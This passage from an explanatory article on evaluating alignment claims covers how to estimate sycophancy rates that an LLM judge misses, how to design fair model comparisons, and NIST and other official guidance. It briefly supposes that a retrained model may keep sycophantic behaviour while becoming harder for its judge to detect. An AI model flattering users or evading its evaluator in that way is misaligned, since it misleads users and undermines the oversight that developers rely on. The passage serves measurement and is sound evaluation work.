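2. Each unflagged reply that people read represents 9,900/500, or 19.8 replies. The one missed case therefore stands for about 20.
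3. The estimated total is 80 cases in 10,000 replies, a rate of 0.8%.
4. One case in 500 is compatible with a true share anywhere from almost zero to 1.1% of the unflagged replies, which is between about 0 and 110 missed cases. The rate is therefore somewhere between roughly 0.6% and 1.7%.

The same calculation works for more complicated samples. Let $\pi_j$ be the probability that people check reply *j*, and let $y_j$ be 1 if they find the behaviour in it and 0 if not. The estimated rate among *N* replies is

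$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\ \text{checked}}\frac{y_j}{\pi_j}.$$

A team can then check more of the replies the judge was unsure about, where missed cases are most likely, and give each case found there less weight to compensate. Every reply must have some chance of being selected, or the estimate won't cover all the data.

The missed cases matter even more in a comparison. Suppose the developer trains the model further, and the judge then flags only 40 replies, people confirm 24, and a new sample of 500 unflagged replies again contains one case. Confirmed cases have fallen by 60%, but the estimated rate has fallen only from 0.8% to 0.4%, and the new range runs from about 0.2% to 1.3%. The two ranges overlap so much that the developer can't rule out that the behaviour is as common as before and has become harder for the judge to spot. Even finding no cases in 500 unflagged replies would be consistent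 with up to about 70 cases among the 9,900.

Prompts designed to provoke an unwanted behaviour make it common enough to measure with fewer labels. Results on those prompts are useful for comparing how models respond to provocation, but the reduction in that behaviour may be quite different in ordinary use.

### Designing the evaluation

An evaluation that can support a claim of better alignment has seven steps.

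1. Define the behaviour and the prompts before looking at any results. The definition should cover hard cases, such as a model that changes its answer because the user was right, and the prompts should match the claim. A claim about everyday advice needs conversations of several turns, drawn from everyday requests.
2. Give both models the same prompts with the same settings. The difference on each prompt then excludes most of the variation in difficulty. Repeating each conversation also helps, since rerunning the same models moved Pulipaka and colleagues' sycophancy rates by 3 to 5 points.
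3. Hide from the raters which model wrote each reply. Wen and colleagues' raters were blind and still went wrong, so raters also need enough time, the relevant sources and, where possible, a verified answer. For sycophancy, they should judge whether the reply was justified, and a separate question can ask whether they liked it.
4. Draw a new random sample for people to label whenever the model changes. Old labels show only how the judge treated the old model.
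5. Use a judge that played no part in training or in choosing the final version, preferably from an unrelated family. Optimising a model for a judge erodes that judge's agreement with people, as the previous section described. Pulipaka and colleagues ask developers not to train on their judge for this reason.
6. Check length, refusals and ability. A model that refuses every request gives no harmful advice, so the evaluation needs harmless requests too. Ability matters because a model may endorse a false claim out of ignorance. Asking the same question without the user's opinion shows whether the model knew better.
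7. Repeat the training if the claim is about a method. One trained model can support a claim about that model only, because another run with different random choices might turn out differently.

The last step is expensive, and its value depends on how much results vary between training runs. Suppose the sycophancy rate varies between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run each of the old and new methods, chance alone could produce a difference of 8 points. With five runs of each, the margin of error falls to about 4 points.

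### Official guidance

Government bodies have begun to publish fairly general advice on automated evaluation. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft called AI 800-2, which contains voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST invited comments on the draft until the end of March in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In a companion publication on statistics, AI 800-3, NIST used 22 language models and three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can estimate accuracy on similar questions and separate the sources of variation in the scores.

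*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2. The network's ten members include the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, use the same rubrics and graders for every model, and record each change to a protocol. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to focus on qualities that are easy for a machine to score.

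In July 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asked for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better. The institute also warns that an LLM judge may systematically miscount refusals, and recommends that people check some of the outputs. Evaluators should publish the judge's version and prompt, explain how far people checked its verdicts, and disclose any ties to the developer.

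This advice would prevent many bad claims, but an evaluator could follow much of it and still be misled. In the sycophancy example, the judge's interval of 5 to 11 points does not account for the judge's bias. Spot checks would reveal the judge's mistakes, but adjusting the result for those mistakes requires a correction like the one above. Arawjo makes a similar complaint about the NIST and Canadian guidance, which calls for intervals and error mitigation but leaves evaluators to find suitable methods.

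The international guidance deals mainly with capability, meaning what a model can do, and excludes evaluations of propensity, meaning how likely it is to behave in a certain way. Most claims about honesty or sycophancy concern propensity, so developers who make them currently have no detailed official standard to follow.
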